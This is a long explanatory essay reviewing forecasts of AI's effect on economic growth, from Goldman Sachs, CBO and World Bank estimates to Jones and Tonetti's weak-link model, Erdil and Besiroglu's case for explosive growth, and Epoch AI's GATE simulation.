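In 2023, before any of these papers appeared, Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani made a larger estimate. They calculated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth in the ten years after its wide adoption, as Cunningham records. The bank also estimated that AI could at least partly automate as many as 300 million full-time jobs worldwide. Automation on that scale raises output only if the people it displaces find other useful work. In an interview for CNN's *He predicted the ’08 crash* (2024), the bank's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said he expected new jobs to appear elsewhere, but that it was hard to predict how job losses and gains would balance out in the short term.

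The bank's own GDP forecast included much less than 1.5 points from AI. In October 2023, it expected AI to add 0.1 points to American growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, according to Euro2day's *Η Goldman Sachs βλέπει ώθηση στο ΑΕΠ των ΗΠΑ*. That brought its growth forecasts for those years to 2.0% and 2.3%. Companies would need years to adopt the technology, so most of the decade covered by the headline estimate still lay ahead.

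Goldman has since raised its forecast for long-term US growth from 1.75% to 2.5%. *Goldman's chief economist optimistic on AI impact on growth* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026) reports that Hatzius still speaks of about 1.5 points of extra productivity growth a year over a ten-year transition. The forecast rose by half that amount, so the bank apparently doesn't expect all of the productivity effect to show up in GDP growth.

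Other private forecasters are more cautious. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* forecasts in its central case that AI will raise American productivity by around 3.5% over the next decade, roughly a quarter of what Goldman's 1.5 points a year would add. It also models a breakthrough scenario, in which the G7's GDP is 8% higher by 2060, and a disappointing one, in which it is 4% lower.

### What official forecasters assume

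The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, makes one of the smallest allowances for AI, adding 0.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth over the coming decade. It applies this only to the nonfarm business sector, which is about three-quarters of the economy. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) calculate that a boost five times as large would raise GDP by about 5% after ten years, once companies had invested more in response. By the same arithmetic, the CBO's assumption would raise GDP by about 1%, which is very close to Acemoglu's estimate, although the CBO's reasoning is different. According to Quartz, the CBO expects gradual effects because companies take years to build AI tools into their work.

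The allowance doesn't raise the overall forecast much. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that growth will average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, partly because an ageing population slows the growth of the workforce. The agency's growth projections for later years are about the same as in January 2025.

Critics have attacked the assumption from both sides. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the CBO has counted a gain that nobody has yet shown to exist. According to 虎嗅网, he estimates that each 0.1 points of productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, and warns that the government could have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more than planned if the whole recent rise in productivity growth turns out to be an after-effect of the pandemic. The CBO's allowance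 for AI is worth only about a seventh of that $2.2 trillion. It is similar in size to Arnon's very preliminary estimate that AI could save the budget $400 billion over ten years.

Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO, thinks the allowance is too small. He told Columbia Gorge News that he would forecast a bigger boost today, though he doubts anyone can know the right number. With Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner, he examines scenarios in which AI adds a further 0.5 or 1 point a year to TFP growth for thirty years. The smaller boost leaves GDP 16% higher after thirty years than it would otherwise be, and offsets about half of the projected rise in federal debt relative to GDP if Congress doesn't spend the proceeds. The three attach no probabilities to these scenarios, and thirty years of faster growth is a much stronger assumption than the single decade in Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

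The World Bank is concerned with a longer slowdown in the rate at which the world economy can grow without overheating. That rate fell from 3.6% a year in the 2000s to 2.8% in the 2010s, and the Bank expects about 2.2% for this decade, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*. For its June 2026 study of AI and global growth, the Bank built an illustrative productivity scenario that draws on Aghion and Bunel's work (World Bank, 2026).

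The Bank's economists Kenworthy and Papagianni write that, at the midpoint of early estimates, AI would add 0.6 points a year to growth in the 2030s. Added to this decade's rate, that would only return growth to its 2010s rate. Fortune (2026) reports a more hopeful scenario from the Bank, in which managing AI well raises global growth in the 2030s above its 2000s average. Reaching that level from 2.2% would require about 1.4 extra points a year, slightly more than Aghion and Bunel's figure for electrification. The Bank warns that countries without reliable infrastructure and institutions could miss much of the gain.

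### The banks' outlooks for 2027

Wall Street banks expect the American economy to grow 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, down from 2.6% in 2026, according to a December 2026 roundup of their year-end outlooks by the Chinese news site Ifeng. They expect the slowdown mainly because AI investment, the economy's strongest source of growth in 2026, will grow more slowly. JPMorgan's economists compare the economy to an aircraft flying on one engine, but expect only a mild slowdown in AI spending. Bank of America's team warns that a collapse in this spending would hurt share prices, consumption and jobs, and could cause a recession.

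Goldman forecasts growth of 2.4% for 2027, near the top of the range, as Mynet's *Goldman Sachs'tan dünyayı ilgilendiren 2027 uyarısı! Bu senaryo gerçekleşirse* reports. It expects worldwide AI investment to rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027 and to add up to 0.6 points to underlying American growth. In Business Today's *Global economy to grow 2.8% in 2027*, the bank describes this as a first phase, with heavy spending on chips and data centres but limited productivity gains. Larger gains would come in a second phase, when companies across the economy reorganise their work around AI. The 2.4% forecast is therefore equally compatible with Goldman's 1.5-point estimate and with Acemoglu's.

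### One wave of adoption

In the long-run forecasts from Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, and Arnon, companies adopt a technology with a limited set of abilities, and the extra growth fades once they have finished adopting it. Aghion and Bunel say that the gain from automating existing production is temporary. Arnon assumes AI will improve, but only until it saves 40% of labour costs on about 15% of the economy's work.

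That is a sensible way to treat an invention that changes little while it spreads. But if AI keeps learning to do new kinds of work, a second wave of gains could begin before the first had ended. A new gain of 6.8% every decade would make the economy 39% more productive after fifty years. Forecasters who used the formula only once would miss the later gains, even if all their inputs were right for the first ten years.

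Still, repeated waves of this size would add less than 0.7 points a year to growth. Even if AI took over all the labour, at no cost, in the 60% of work that Aghion and Bunel count as exposed, the formula would give a gain of 34%, or about 3% a year for ten years.

Aghion and Bunel think AI could also permanently raise the growth rate by helping people find new ideas. Their example is GNoME, a system that proposes new materials, which laboratories still have to test. They leave this effect out of the 0.68 estimate because they consider it too hard to quantify.

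## Jones and Tonetti's model of the tasks that hold back growth

Hulten's formula suits a technology that makes a small part of the economy's work cheaper. If AI takes over half of all work, or nearly all of it, the effect on growth depends mainly on the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model around those tasks in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit it to about 70 years of American data and use it to project future growth. They find that automation makes growth accelerate, but slowly. Even if every machine improved as fast as computers have, growth would take decades to explode.

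### Why every task matters

Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for tasks that production can't do without. The idea owes much to the economist Michael Kremer, who drew on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A rubber seal called an O-ring became brittle in the cold and leaked, and the failure of this one cheap part destroyed the shuttle. Jones also points out that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but the user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

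In the model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks then combine into total output, Y:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ is the amount of the first task, Y₂ the amount of the second, and so on. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, so doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another.

Suppose production needs only two tasks, and the economy does 100 units of each. With σ at 0.5, the equation reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂, which gives an output of 50. Doubling the first task to 200 units raises output to about 67. Even with an infinite amount of the first task, its term only drops to zero, so output can't exceed 100, the amount of the second task.

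At σ = 0.5, each task's term in the sum is proportional to its share of total spending. So in general, if AI makes tasks that account for a share s of spending free and unlimited, and the inputs to all other tasks stay the same, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Similarly, if a flight takes up half the time of a journey, making the flight instant halves the total travel time.

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer (1/0.98). Making half of all tasks free would double output, and making 99% free would multiply it by 100. Most of the gain therefore comes very late. Output is 50 times its original level when 98% of tasks are free, so freeing the next 1% adds slightly more output than all the earlier automation.

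For other values of σ, the multiple is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows how much the result depends on σ.

| Tasks that become free, as a share of spending | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

At σ = 1 or above, making even one task free and unlimited would give infinite output. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 in their main calculations. They estimate that cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP, so at that value, automating all of it perfectly would raise output by less than 20%. The 19% gain in Jones's essay from replacing half of all inputs matches the formula's result at σ = 0.2.

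These multiples leave out a potentially large gain, because they assume that the people who did the newly free tasks don't move to other work. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). The gain from free software would double to about 4%, and the gain from automating all cognitive work would rise from 19% to 78%, again with σ at 0.3. These are upper limits, since an accountant can't immediately become an electrician, but they show that the small numbers above result partly from holding everything else fixed. Jones and Tonetti present these examples as warm-up exercises, and workers can move between tasks in their full model.

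### Baumol's cost disease and the falling share of computers

In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) uses "Baumol's cost disease" as another name for the bottlenecks that could limit AI. The term refers to the drift of spending towards whatever improves slowest.

Suppose half of spending initially goes to a task that improves by 10% a year and half to one that never improves, σ is 0.5, and workers don't move between the tasks. Output at first grows by 5% a year. After 23 years, the improving task is nine times as productive as it was and is still improving by 10% a year, but it accounts for only 10% of spending, so it adds just one percentage point to growth.

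Something like this has happened to computers. The share of American business income that went to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, although computers are far more widely used. Their price has fallen faster than their use has grown, as one would expect if σ is below 1. Jones thinks AI could also be used everywhere while its owners receive a modest share of income.

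The evidence from computers is suggestive, but it can't determine σ. In the model, computers' share of income falls when computing gets cheaper and rises when computers take on new tasks. The second effect may have outweighed the first for a few years in the 1990s, when the share rose. If heavy spending on AI data centres raises the share again, that would also be compatible with a low σ.

### How hard tasks are to replace

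Most of the evidence for σ = 0.3 comes from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, who argue for an average elasticity of 0.3. Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. When machines become cheaper, firms can use more of them in the tasks machines already do and also give them tasks that people used to do. The second response makes replacing workers easier than replacing one task with another, so Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on σ.

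The argument is sensible, but an upper limit of 0.7 would still allow a σ of 0.5 or 0.6, and the table shows how much difference that makes. Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, took their value of 0.5 from earlier research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who drew on an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates for occupations are above 1. Estimates for occupations may be too high for tasks, because a firm may be able to use more nurses and fewer engineers even if it can't skip a step in treating a patient.

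Replacing workers with AI may become harder as AI spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the automation of computer vision, where a firm pays a fixed cost to train a system and then a small cost each time it uses the system. In the model, automation reaches 23% of firms, with 60% of employment, by 2035, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1 over that period. This elasticity is a broader measure than Jones and Tonetti's σ because it includes tasks moving from people to machines. But the result suggests that forecasts based on the early, easy stage of automation could underestimate how hard the later stages will be.

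### What automation contributed after 1950

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to ask how much past growth came from automation. They first show that a smooth switch from a worker to a machine adds nothing to TFP when it happens, because a firm switches at the point where the two cost the same. The gain comes afterward, as the machine keeps improving. If a clerk and a machine can each process a batch of forms for $10, the firm saves nothing on the day it replaces the clerk. But if the machine then improves by 3.6% a year and the clerk would not have improved at all, the same batch costs about $5 after twenty years.

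To measure this gain, they need to separate improvements in machines from improvements in people, which the official statistics don't do. They get around this with what they call one key assumption and one "heroic measurement".

Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. They defend this with the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks which are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. Long calculations are slow and expensive for people, for example, while walking across a cluttered room is easy for them and hard for a robot. The assumption matters because automation leaves the same number of workers with fewer tasks. Each remaining task then has more workers, which raises measured output per worker even if nobody has become better at anything. If the automated tasks used a lot of labour, this effect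 explains more of the past rise in output per worker, and people's improvement explains less.

The most ambitious measurement is the share of tasks that machines did in each decade. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on every industry, but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could do in principle, and to estimate how far each task had been automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In 2023 people still received 58% of the income for doing the other 19% of tasks, which illustrates the idea of a weak link.

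The part of productivity growth that works through labour was 2.3% a year. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks explains 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points, which leaves roughly −0.1 points for people getting better at their tasks and for everything else. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, and capital received 35% of income on average, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people (−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2). The gap is at least 3 points in all six sectors Jones and Tonetti study, and it is 9.5 points in computer manufacturing.

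People have hardly improved since 1950, not counting the gains from more schooling, which TFP growth already excludes. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduates would be than those of 1950 at writing essays or solving systems of equations without a computer, and the answer is probably not much.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. TFP growth in private business would have been at least 87% lower. Machines would have become extremely cheap at the third of tasks they already did, and almost all income would have gone to people doing the rest. For the sectors where the data start in 1987, freezing automation in that year would have removed 57% of TFP growth in car manufacturing, 50% in retail and 20% in computer manufacturing. These figures are lower partly because the later start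 gives the losses less time to build up.

The 87% loss depends heavily on σ and on ChatGPT's answers. With σ at 0.1, the loss is 57%. With σ at 0.5, it is 134%, so TFP would have fallen. If tasks were automated at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. ChatGPT's answers could easily be that far off, because the share of retail work that machines did in 1957 depends on how finely one divides the work, and the estimate counts every task equally. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its consistency, which would help with random errors but not with a mistake ChatGPT makes every time.

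### Two simulations of the future

In their simulations, Jones and Tonetti let the economy spend part of its output on research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. This feedback makes growth accelerate, but weak links in research and in the production of goods slow it down.

In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. Jones and Tonetti compare three possibilities for the very long run: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. With full automation, growth explodes. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate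 at which the model assumes people improve. But the three paths are practically the same for the first 75 years, so whether some jobs will always need a person has almost no effect on growth this century.

In the other simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy could produce an infinite amount, and the model leaves out physical limits such as energy, so the date marks the point where its equations stop being useful. The simulation begins in 2020, but the American economy has not been growing at more than 4% a year since then. If the break with the past is only beginning now, all these dates should be several years later.

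The simulations differ because of one number, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. When total output grows by 1% and research spending grows with it, the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth sets off a larger one and growth explodes. They put Φ at 2.06 for an economy like the computer industry and 0.95 for one that continues past patterns.

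Because 0.95 is close to 1, even the second economy would eventually grow by 19% a year, after a very long transition. That figure assumes that the population grows by 1% a year. With the 0.33% labour-force growth in the Anthropic scenarios, it would be about 6%. A slightly higher σ would also push the economy over the threshold. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, a σ of 0.5 gives a Φ of 1.3. Yet a rough formula in their appendix puts an explosion from today's 2% growth more than 150 years away. How fast machines take over new tasks therefore matters more for the next few decades than whether the economy crosses the threshold.

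The results have changed between versions of the paper. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February 2026 talk, gives the gap between machines and people as 5 points a year, compared with at least 3 in the later version. Jones's slow simulation showed incomes in 2060 at 19% above trend in February, 13% in March and 15% in May. The fast simulation has become faster and now reaches 13% growth by 2040, with σ at 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The slow simulation has stayed slow throughout, which is some reassurance that its result doesn't depend on one set of inputs.

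### Will the last tasks take decades?

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak in 2026, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blogger accepts much of the model but disputes the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they barely reflect AI that can learn many kinds of work. If robots can do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, human workers stop being the weak links, and the value of σ matters much less. Jones and Tonetti's equations support this point, since growth explodes in them once machines do everything.

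The argument is weaker on the date, which depends on AI's rapid progress in computer-based tasks continuing in physical ones, and on ordinary engineering solving the remaining problems with robot hardware. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some work for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor replies that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that the rest won't matter for industrial expansion. But GDP includes everything people buy, so if parents still want human teachers and spend a growing part of their income on them, measured growth slows even while factories expand quickly.

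Another criticism is that AI could change numbers that are fixed in the model. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that AI may help researchers combine earlier work and choose better experiments, so that the same research budget produces more ideas. The model also has a single stock of ideas that improves machines across all tasks, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular, the feedback at the centre of Davidson and his co-authors' work. This seems to me the most serious gap in the simulations, because a technology that improves its own development could behave very differently from tractors or spreadsheets.

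Coey also expects companies to aim research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest. But they have always had that incentive, and the historical rate of automation already reflects it. His objection is stronger if AI makes hard-to-automate tasks easier to target than before. He also suggests adding "digital workers" to Jones and Tonetti's model, which already lets machines replace people completely within a task. The new element would be a single system that learns many tasks at once, whereas machines in the model take over tasks gradually. Coey acknowledges that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

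The model also has a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat a new method, such as ploughing with a satellite-guided tractor, as a better way of doing an old task. They considered adding new products, but decided that this would make the model much more complicated and produce similar results. So the model mostly leaves out the gains from new kinds of goods and work, which critics also found missing from Acemoglu's estimate.

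Jones and Tonetti answer the faster forecasts mainly with their computer-industry simulation. They regard it as one extreme and the continuation of past trends as the other, and they expect the real transition to mix the two. As evidence for delay, Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. He also cites radiologists, whom the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training. There are more radiologists today and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Both cases involve AI built for a narrow purpose, so they are better evidence about how long adoption takes than about how long general-purpose AI will need to learn the remaining tasks.

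Jones is more optimistic about the technology than the slow gains in the simulation might suggest. At the San Francisco Fed, he said he could imagine AI replacing him as a researcher within five years, but expected managers to last much longer, perhaps because people will insist on a human checking AI's decisions. He thinks AI will change the economy profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five. He also worries that the weak links that slow growth make the economy easy to disrupt. Someone who used AI to attack the financial system could do great damage long before the large economic gains arrived.

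## Erdil and Besiroglu's case for 30% growth

Jones and Tonetti focus mostly on the decades when people still do some essential work. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask how fast the economy would grow once AI could do most or all of that work. They think explosive growth would then be about as likely as not this century.

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output in a year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a slump doesn't count. At 30% a year, the world economy would double every 2.6 years and be about 14 times its starting size after ten.

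### People, ideas and AI workers

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses the same threshold and supplies much of the argument. In Davidson's figures, yearly growth in world output first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, the extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 in the richest countries, where families began to have fewer children as incomes rose. AI systems that could replace workers would restore it, because a richer economy could build more of them.

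The ancient growth figures are very uncertain, and many economists see one jump around the Industrial Revolution instead of a long acceleration. Davidson's best evidence for the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had long been cut off from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. With only five regions, the match could be partly due to luck or geography.

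Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%. He sees a more than 30% chance that sufficiently capable AI will arrive in time and, if it does, a more than one-in-three chance that it will cause explosive growth. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow, since a population that grows more slowly will supply fewer new researchers.

### An economy that can buy workers

Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard production function:

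Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L the number of workers, K the amount of capital and A the level of technology. If L is fixed, doubling capital raises output by only 23%, and it takes ten times as much capital to double output. An office, for example, gains little from giving each employee a tenth laptop. But if the economy can also buy AI workers, it can double both labor and capital, which doubles output, and the extra output pays for more AI workers and machines.

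Erdil and Besiroglu start from an American economy with 180 million workers, $70 trillion of capital and $20 trillion of output a year. They estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on chip prices and a rough assumption that the human brain performs 10^15 calculations a second. The average American worker produces about $111,000 a year, so an equally productive AI worker would pay for itself within months.

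In this model, $100 spent on the best mix of AI workers and other capital (about 70 to 30) produces about $150 of output a year. If the economy saves 20% of that, it adds $30 to the original $100. The $130 then produces $195 the next year, and output keeps growing by 30% a year without any improvement in technology. That rate is the threshold for explosive growth. The table shows the model's results when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

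| Change to the calculation | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 30% |
| The economy saves 40% of its output | 60% |
| An AI worker costs $7,500 | 49% |
| New investment takes about three years to have its effect | 19% |
| Chips lose 30% of their value a year and other capital 6.5% | 7% |
| Every AI worker also needs a $100,000 robot | 7% |
| Matching a brain takes ten times as much computing | 6% |

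Erdil and Besiroglu leave out depreciation, although they assume elsewhere that a chip lasts three years. They point out that even with 30% depreciation, a 40% saving rate, which some East Asian countries have reached, would be enough. They also treat investment delays as a minor correction, but here the delays reduce growth to well below their threshold. The robot row is probably too pessimistic, since much work needs no robot and mass production would make robots cheaper.

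The price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years. If that continues, an AI worker will cost a sixteenth as much after ten years, and growth will be far above 30% even with depreciation. So Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is much stronger for AI that arrives in the 2030s or later than for AI at 2023 prices.

### When technology improves as well

Growth in this calculation is fast but steady. It accelerates if the economy also spends some of its output on research, because any number of factories can use the same idea. Doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output even without new ideas, and better technology then raises output further.

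Ideas do get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate, in effect, that doubling research effort eventually improves American technology by only about 25%. Even so, doubling every input would raise output 2.5 times, and the economy could afford the next doubling sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates in this way whenever

r + d > 1

Here r is the percentage improvement in technology from 1% more research effort, about 0.32 by Bloom's estimate, and d is the percentage increase in output from 1% more of every input that money can buy, with technology held fixed. Today those inputs include capital but not people, so d is about 0.3 and r + d is about 0.62. If AI can replace workers, d rises to 1 and r + d to 1.32. The sum stays above 1 as long as d is above 0.68, so inputs in fixed supply, such as land, could account for almost a third of production without preventing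 the acceleration.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay on both reports, objects that r probably won't stay at 0.32, because adding AI researchers would bring smaller and smaller gains without a major technological breakthrough. The essay partly overlooks that 0.32 already allows for ideas getting harder to find. But Bloom's data come from an economy whose research effort grew by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether the figure would hold at 30%. If r fell to zero and land or energy held back output even slightly, the sum would be below 1 and growth would eventually fade.

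### A burst of growth from rapid automation

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could be explosive for a while even if people keep some tasks forever. When the other tasks become practically free and everyone moves to the share f of tasks that people still do, output is multiplied by (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). This is the weak-link formula from the previous section, with workers free to move. The last column below gives the longest transition over which growth would still average 30% a year.

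| Share of tasks still done by people | σ | Rise in output | Longest transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 100-fold | 17.6 years |
| 10% | 0.3 | 27-fold | 12.5 years |
| 25% | 0.5 | 16-fold | 10.6 years |
| 25% | 0.33 | 8-fold | 7.9 years |
| 50% | 0.5 | 4-fold | 5.3 years |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, so even on their view of weak links, automating 90% of work in a decade would produce explosive growth. But they don't expect automation to happen nearly that fast.

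Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the least robust of their arguments because the formula assumes that AI can supply unlimited work on every automated task. If AI never supplies more than nine times as much work as people did, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, which is fewer than the number of people employed in the United States.

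### Nine counterarguments and their odds

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine reasons why such capable AI might not lead to explosive growth. They give each a verbal rating that corresponds to a range of probabilities.

| Possible obstacle | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Limited energy, land or capital | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | 10–33% |
| Difficulty in making AI do what people intend | 10–33% |
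| Statistics that miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research that is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| Demand for goods and services from people | 1–10% |
| The failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

If the nine obstacles were independent, the midpoint of each range would imply only a 24% chance of avoiding them all. Erdil and Besiroglu instead put the overall chance of explosive growth at 33–66%, given AI that can do most or all tasks. Their short summary, Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, puts it at perhaps slightly better than even. They expect the obstacles to be correlated, since AI that is very good at solving problems could get around several of them. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how strong the correlation is, and much of the difference between 24% and even odds depends on it.

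Erdil and Besiroglu discuss regulation at the greatest length. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, which need too much hardware to hide easily, or require human supervision of AI in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such limits would last for decades, because better chips and software would let ever smaller groups train capable systems. They compare the likely outcome to nuclear arms control, which has not stopped proliferation. They also cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got around the bans, and the government had repealed them by the 1840s.

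The English example is about keeping a technology from foreigners, which is much harder than stopping a hospital from replacing its doctors. Matt Clancy, an economist who debated Besiroglu in Asterisk, lists existing requirements of this kind, including drug trials, planning permission and licences for lawyers and plumbers. Davidson answers that a single country without these barriers would be enough, because its economy would outgrow the rest.

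If automation is slow, even an enormous gain in output could fall short of 30% growth a year. A 10,000-fold rise over 80 years, for example, would average about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition to full automation would take at most 30 to 40 years. They rely on estimates that full automation needs at most ten billion times as much computing as the first AI with a noticeable effect on growth. Those estimates are less useful for predicting how long it takes to develop good robots or reorganise companies. But because the tasks not yet automated would limit output, growth would be faster near the end of the transition.

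Unreliable AI would have a similar effect to slow automation. If companies can't trust AI to act as they intend, people have to supervise it or make the important decisions themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could prevent explosive growth if it left a quarter of tasks to people and σ were about a third.

### Energy, chips and investment

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that sunlight brings the Earth about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that people could build on about a hundred times as much land as they do now. At 30% growth a year, a hundredfold expansion would take more than 17 years, so neither limit need prevent an explosive period. The more immediate question is how quickly companies can build power stations and chip factories. Here they point to China's catch-up growth, which reached about 15% a year at its fastest, and they think AI could help double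 that rate.

AI investment has risen quickly since 2023. OpenAI's Stargate project alone has commitments of $500 billion for data centres. If all of the $1.8 trillion in AI investment that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2027 were spent on AI workers at $15,000 each, it would buy 120 million of them, equal to about 3% of the world's 3.6 billion workers. Spending on this scale could support explosive growth only if AI workers became much cheaper or investment kept rising steeply for several more years.

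They would also need electricity. An Nvidia H100, the chip behind the $15,000 estimate, draws up to 700 watts and does about as many calculations a second as Erdil and Besiroglu assume for a brain. Running 120 million of these chips would take about 84 gigawatts. Matching the world's human workforce would take about 2,500 gigawatts, or roughly 70% of the electricity the world now generates. More efficient chips would lower both figures, but power supply is a much tighter limit than sunlight.

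### The GATE model

Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their paper, built many of these ideas into a simulation of the world economy. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three connected parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into computing power, allowing for better software. The second converts computing power into automation. Using more computing power for training increases the range of tasks AI can do, and the rest runs the "digital workers" that do them. The third combines digital workers, people and capital to produce output, some of which pays for more computing power.

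An imaginary planner divides output among consumption, chips, other capital, and hardware and software research to make people as well off as possible over time. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how much computing each further step of automation needs.

In the default simulation, growth can pass 20% a year when 30% of tasks are automated, and it reaches 30% when AI can do 50 to 70% of tasks. The simulated world economy grows by 23% in 2027, a figure that astonished the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Epoch AI also considers that figure extremely unlikely, and warns in its guide to the model that the model's numbers are not its own forecasts.

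GATE's default σ of about 0.6 explains much of its fast growth. At that value, automating half of all labour tasks multiplies output by 5.8 once workers have moved to other tasks and firms have invested. Charles Jones calculates a 19% gain, assuming a much lower σ and no movement of workers between tasks. Epoch AI took its σ from the kind of study whose estimates Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit. Automating 30% of tasks in GATE and then stopping would raise output to about 2.5 times its starting level, which takes five years at 20% growth. Very fast growth at that stage could therefore be temporary, ending once output reaches a higher level.

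Epoch AI tried to slow growth in the simulation with three optional settings: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and workers can't move to new tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12% a year when 40% of tasks are automated, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

These settings don't change the most important assumption, which is that automation eventually reaches 100%. Investors may fear that it will stop at 30%, but in the simulation it always continues. If humans always had to do some tasks, growth would eventually fall to the rate of population growth, because GATE has no technological progress outside AI. Giving land and natural resources a share in production would also make growth fade. The default share is zero, but users can raise it to 0.3, at which point doubling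 all AI workers and capital increases output by only 62%. Either change could still allow a period of explosive growth first.

In its launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out progress in other technologies, which would speed growth. It also acknowledges that AI would need robots and other equipment for many of the tasks it does in the simulation, a requirement that the model omits and that would slow growth.

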